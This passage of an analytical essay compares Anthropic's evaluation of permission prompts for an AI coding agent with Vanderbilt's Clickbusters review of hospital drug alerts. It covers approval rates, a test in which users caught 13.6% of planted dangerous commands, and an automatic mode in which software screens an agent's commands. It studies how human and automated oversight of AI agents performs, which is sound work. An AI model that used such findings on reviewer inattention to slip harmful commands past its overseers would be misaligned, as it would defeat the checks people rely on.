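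Anthropic concluded from this study that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The later test with planted commands supports this better than the usage study, which measured what people did but not how many errors they caught.

### Hospital alerts that clinicians dismiss

Hospital alerts reverse the roles, with software checking the person. For example, when a doctor prescribes a drug that reacts badly with another, the records system may show a warning, which the doctor either accepts or overrides. Like a permission prompt, the alert is based on the assumption that making someone stop will make them think.

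Clinicians override most alerts. McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, cite studies with override rates from 49% to 96%, mainly for drug warnings. *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) reports that clinicians don't accept about 90% of alerts, sometimes for valid reasons, such as the alert being irrelevant or badly timed. A high override rate can therefore mean that clinicians are ignoring useful alerts or that the hospital is showing them unhelpful ones.

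Vanderbilt had 419 alerts of its general type in use before its review. The system displayed them 488,425 times a week, and 42,982 of those interrupted the clinician's work. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of all alerts and 9.1% of the interrupting ones.

The hospital's programme, Clickbusters, asked clinicians and other staff to pick an alert and work through ten steps. Participants looked at how the alert worked, how often clinicians accepted it and why it was created. They read examples, especially ones that clinicians had dismissed, wrote to the people who saw the alert most, and checked the medical evidence. Then they decided whether to keep, change or remove the alert, discussed this with the people responsible, tested any change in a separate copy of the system, released it and watched the results.

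To decide which alerts needed attention first, the organisers calculated a burden score:

burden = times shown + 10 × interrupting alerts overridden

The alerts about flu vaccination appeared 39,740 times and clinicians overrode 6,681 of the interrupting ones, which gives a score of 106,550. The score doesn't account for the harm an alert might prevent, so a warning about a fatal drug reaction and a billing reminder would rank equally if their counts were the same. That is acceptable for choosing which alerts to review, because the later steps consider the medical evidence, but it would be a bad way to choose which alerts to remove.

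The programme was also a competition, with trophies and gift cards. One prize went to whoever removed the most clicks, which could tempt people to turn off too much. But the programme's sponsors or the relevant clinical committees decided on each recommended change, according to VUMC (2022), the medical center's news service.

| | March to May 2020 | June to September 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
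| Alerts reviewed | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| Left as they were | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Changed | 13 | 29 | 42 |
| Turned off | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Fewer alerts shown per week | 49,026 | 22,201 | 71,227 |

McCoy and colleagues report a reduction of 15.43%, which is the sum of the percentages for the two rounds. The drop of 71,227 alerts per week is 14.6% of the original weekly total. They adjusted the counts for the pandemic and other outside changes, based on how much unmodified alerts rose or fell.

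One alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of the 71,227. A primary care doctor with no certificate in modifying the records system found that it was unnecessary. Without that alert, the reduction would have been about 6%. A hospital that wants quick results might therefore start by listing its most frequent alerts and asking the people who see them whether they are useful.

Most of the other work involved repairing alerts. One participant replaced an interrupting alert about high blood pressure in children with a marker beside the reading in the patient's chart. Another narrowed an alert about bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants, and made it easier to act on.

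McCoy and colleagues don't report the acceptance rate after the programme, but clinicians would still have ignored nearly all of the remaining alerts. Even if the programme had removed only alerts that nobody accepted, the rate would have risen from 1.5% to just under 1.8%.

### Whether removing alerts did any harm

In the Clickbusters method, participants are supposed to monitor an alert after changing it, along with any related quality-of-care measures, and keep the old version in case they need to restore it. The published results show that clinicians saw fewer alerts, but they include no patient outcomes, so they don't show whether patients remained as safe as before. Any benefit from an alert about chronic illness would also come slowly, so any harm from removing it might never show up as an incident.

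*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review, concludes that alerts improve prescribing but that their effect on patients is unclear. Only 11 of its studies reported patient outcomes, although most of those found a benefit. A hospital therefore can't assume that an alert with a low acceptance rate does nothing.

Studies seldom measure harm because it is rare and takes longer to appear. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* (2024) reviewed studies of drug alerts in primary and long-term care. Fourteen measured prescribing errors per patient, while only two measured deaths and two measured hospital admissions.

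Another hospital judged its alerts by risk more directly. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) describes a survey of doctors about 35 types of alert. The patient safety and medical information departments then removed two types because they thought doing so posed little risk. They kept the alert that doctors disliked most, which notified them that pharmacists would no longer check a prescription because it had come in too late. Doctors may find that alert annoying, but the information is useful.

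Clinicians seem to accept some useless warnings when enough is at stake. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, an interview study of staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, one clinician found false alarms tolerable for more serious problems. Another often disagreed with the alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and didn't think it had ever helped them catch a new case. Both can be right, because an alert that helps one doctor in 500 would look useless to nearly all of them.

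### What the two organisations measured

| Measurement | Anthropic | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| How people responded | They approved 93% of prompts, later 97% | They accepted 1.5% of alerts, and 9.1% of interrupting ones |
| Share of dangerous cases that people caught | 13.6% of planted commands | Not reported |
| How often there was something to catch | Not reported | Participants read examples, but the paper gives no overall figure |
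| Whether the new arrangement worked | Auto mode judged the same planted commands | Staff tested that changed alerts appeared when they should |
| Harm | Flagged sessions in both modes, before the change of default | The method calls for monitoring, but the paper reports no results |

Anthropic has the better evidence on whether people catch errors. But it hasn't published how often a permission prompt contains a dangerous command, so nobody can work out what the prompts were worth. If one prompt in 1,000 did, users with a catch rate of 13.6% would read about 7,400 prompts to stop one dangerous command, which would take around ten hours at five seconds each. With a catch rate of 5%, they would need to read 20,000 prompts, which would take about 28 hours. Even 28 hours could be worthwhile if the command would have wiped a company's main database. The case for replacing the prompts therefore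 depends less on the low catch rate than on the finding that software stops far more of the same commands with much less effort.

Anthropic's results fit the case where reviewers miss the errors, and the first response is normally to improve the review. Showing fewer prompts would probably not have been enough, because testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Clearer prompts, such as ones that state what a command would delete, might have helped, but Anthropic reports no test of them. Auto mode may itself be a partial fix, because users now see a prompt mainly when the software has blocked something, so a larger share of prompts should deserve attention. Planting dangerous commands in those prompts would show whether users now catch more of them.

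Vanderbilt had the opposite gap, because it didn't measure how many real dangers clinicians caught with or without each alert. Its participants did examine each alert closely enough to tell a badly designed one from a useful one that people ignored. Anthropic's overall figures don't show that difference for separate kinds of command. The hospital could have kept a removed alert running without showing it to clinicians and checked a sample of the patients it would have flagged, much as the insurer does with letters that its old rule would have escalated.

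Either organisation could have learned more by making the change for a random half of its users first. Anthropic had enough accounts to compare serious harm in the two halves without relying on which mode people chose. Vanderbilt might have had too few cases of harm for that, but it could at least have compared how often patients received the care the alert recommended.

Vanderbilt's informatics team reviews every alert once or twice a year, which gives it a regular chance to find its mistakes. Anthropic lets each user switch back to manual approval, but it didn't say in its announcement what result would make it restore the prompts for everyone.
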